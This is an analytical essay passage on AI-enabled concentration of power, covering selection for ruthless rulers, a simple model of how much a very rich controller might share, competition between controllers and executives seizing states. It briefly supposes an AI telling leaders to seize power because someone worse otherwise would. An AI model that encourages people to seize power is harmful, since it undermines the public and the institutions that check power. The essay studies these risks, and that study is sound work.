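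A commenter on *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, an online essay about weapons that are easier to use than to stop, argued that rulers listened to ordinary people because they were dangerous, not because they were productive. The commenter pointed out that slaves were productive and their owners exploited them anyway, and gave firearms much of the credit for democracy because they let a peasant kill a knight. Danger seems to be only part of the explanation, since governments facing revolution have also been more generous when they needed workers to tax. Someone who controlled robot soldiers and workers would have neither reason to share, because they would not need to fear ordinary people or tax their work.

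### Why weak selection could matter more

If AI makes a ruler's supporters unnecessary, who wins power matters far more, even if the contest favours ruthlessness no more than before. Suppose supporters can force a ruler to share 40 per cent of the state's income, and that one contender would willingly share 1 per cent and another 20 per cent. While the ruler needs supporters, either contender would have to share 40 per cent, so it makes little difference to the public which of them wins. Once AI replaces the supporters, the first would share only 1 per cent and the second 20 per cent.

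Weak selection for ruthlessness also has its largest proportional effect on the chance of an extremely ruthless ruler. In the earlier example, with five contenders and a correlation of 0.3 between ruthlessness and performance, the most ruthless 1 per cent of contenders would make up about 2.1 per cent of winners. So selection that historians would struggle to detect could double the chance of the worst kind of ruler. Any tendency for such people to enter the contest more often would raise that chance further.

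A country with a bad ruler can normally hope for a better successor. Herd imagines a controller who rules for centuries. If AI made that possible, one contest might decide how people lived for a very long time, and no later winners would balance a bad one.

### How little generosity might cost

The best reason for optimism is that a very rich controller could make everyone comfortable while giving up almost nothing. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* argues that if a handful of executives and politicians controlled nearly all labour, everyone would live well even if only a few of them committed to a permanent welfare payment.

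A simple model shows how this could work. Let s be the share of his wealth that a controller gives away, and let a be the weight he puts on other people's benefit compared with his own. Suppose also that doubling anyone's wealth always adds the same amount to their wellbeing, which economists represent with a logarithm. The controller then chooses s to make this as large as possible:

ln(1 − s) + a·ln(s)

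The best choice is

s = a/(1 + a)

If a is 0.01, he gives away about 1 per cent, however rich he is. If AI made the world economy 1,000 times larger and he owned all of it, that 1 per cent would be worth ten times what the world produces today.

One reader of the Forethought note objected that people's needs are never fully met. People in rich countries have far more than they need to survive, yet they keep wanting more and give little to strangers. The controller in the model never stops wanting more either, but still gives 1 per cent away, so endless wants alone do not defeat the argument. The argument fails if he puts no weight on strangers, or if he enjoys having power over them. The commenter on the essay about weapons thought that many people have a much stronger urge to dominate than to help. Great wealth would also make cruelty cheap, so the result would depend on which urge was stronger.

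Whoever controls the AI might not want other people around. In the discussion of Davidson's note, one reader suggested that Hitler looked after his inner circle because he needed its help, and might have killed most of humanity if he could have replaced people with AIs he preferred. Another thought a ruler would keep humans alive, because nearly everything people want once they are fed and safe involves how other people feel about them. The first replied that AI companions could be funnier, kinder and more attractive than people, and that a ruler who wants company may want companions who fear him. No past case can test this, because every tyrant so far has depended on other people for company and help.

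cousin_it expects the least caring controllers to win because competition could put generous ones at a disadvantage. If one controller gives away 1 per cent of his wealth every year, after 50 years he will have about 40 per cent less than an otherwise identical rival who gives nothing. That gap could be fatal if the richer controller could conquer the poorer one, but it would hardly matter if both were safe from attack. The essay on weapons argues that a weaker controller could still deter a stronger one, as North Korea deters the United States with nuclear weapons. cousin_it replied that those weapons protect the North Korean regime from foreigners, but its people have no protection from the regime.

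### Winning a market or seizing a state

Davidson's argument is about someone who seizes power, which the winner of an AI race may never do. The head of a firm that sells the best AI still has to obey the courts, and a legislature can tax the firm's profits and share them out, however selfish he is. His character would matter much less than a dictator's. He might also be less ruthless, since he could win customers without overthrowing a government.

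The danger is that his position might later give him a chance to take over the state. Suppose ten leaders get such a chance, one after another, and only one is willing to use it. Even if luck alone put all ten in charge of their firms, the willing one will end up ruling. This could be a much stronger selection effect than any in the commercial race before it.

Herd thinks decent people might seize power too, because their AI would tell them that someone worse would do it if they refused. If he is right, those who seize power would be kinder on average, but more people would try to seize it. An AI might also give this advice to a vain leader, who would probably be quicker to believe it.

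Having more than one controller can reduce the importance of any single person's character. Herd thinks a small, cooperative group would be safer than one ruler, because combining its members' wishes would dilute those of a sadist. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* recommends far more people, between about 10,000 and a million, if they differ from one another as much as randomly chosen people do. It adds that the bad selection effects of many routes to concentrated power are a reason to spread power more widely still. A small group would offer much less protection if one leader had chosen all the other members.
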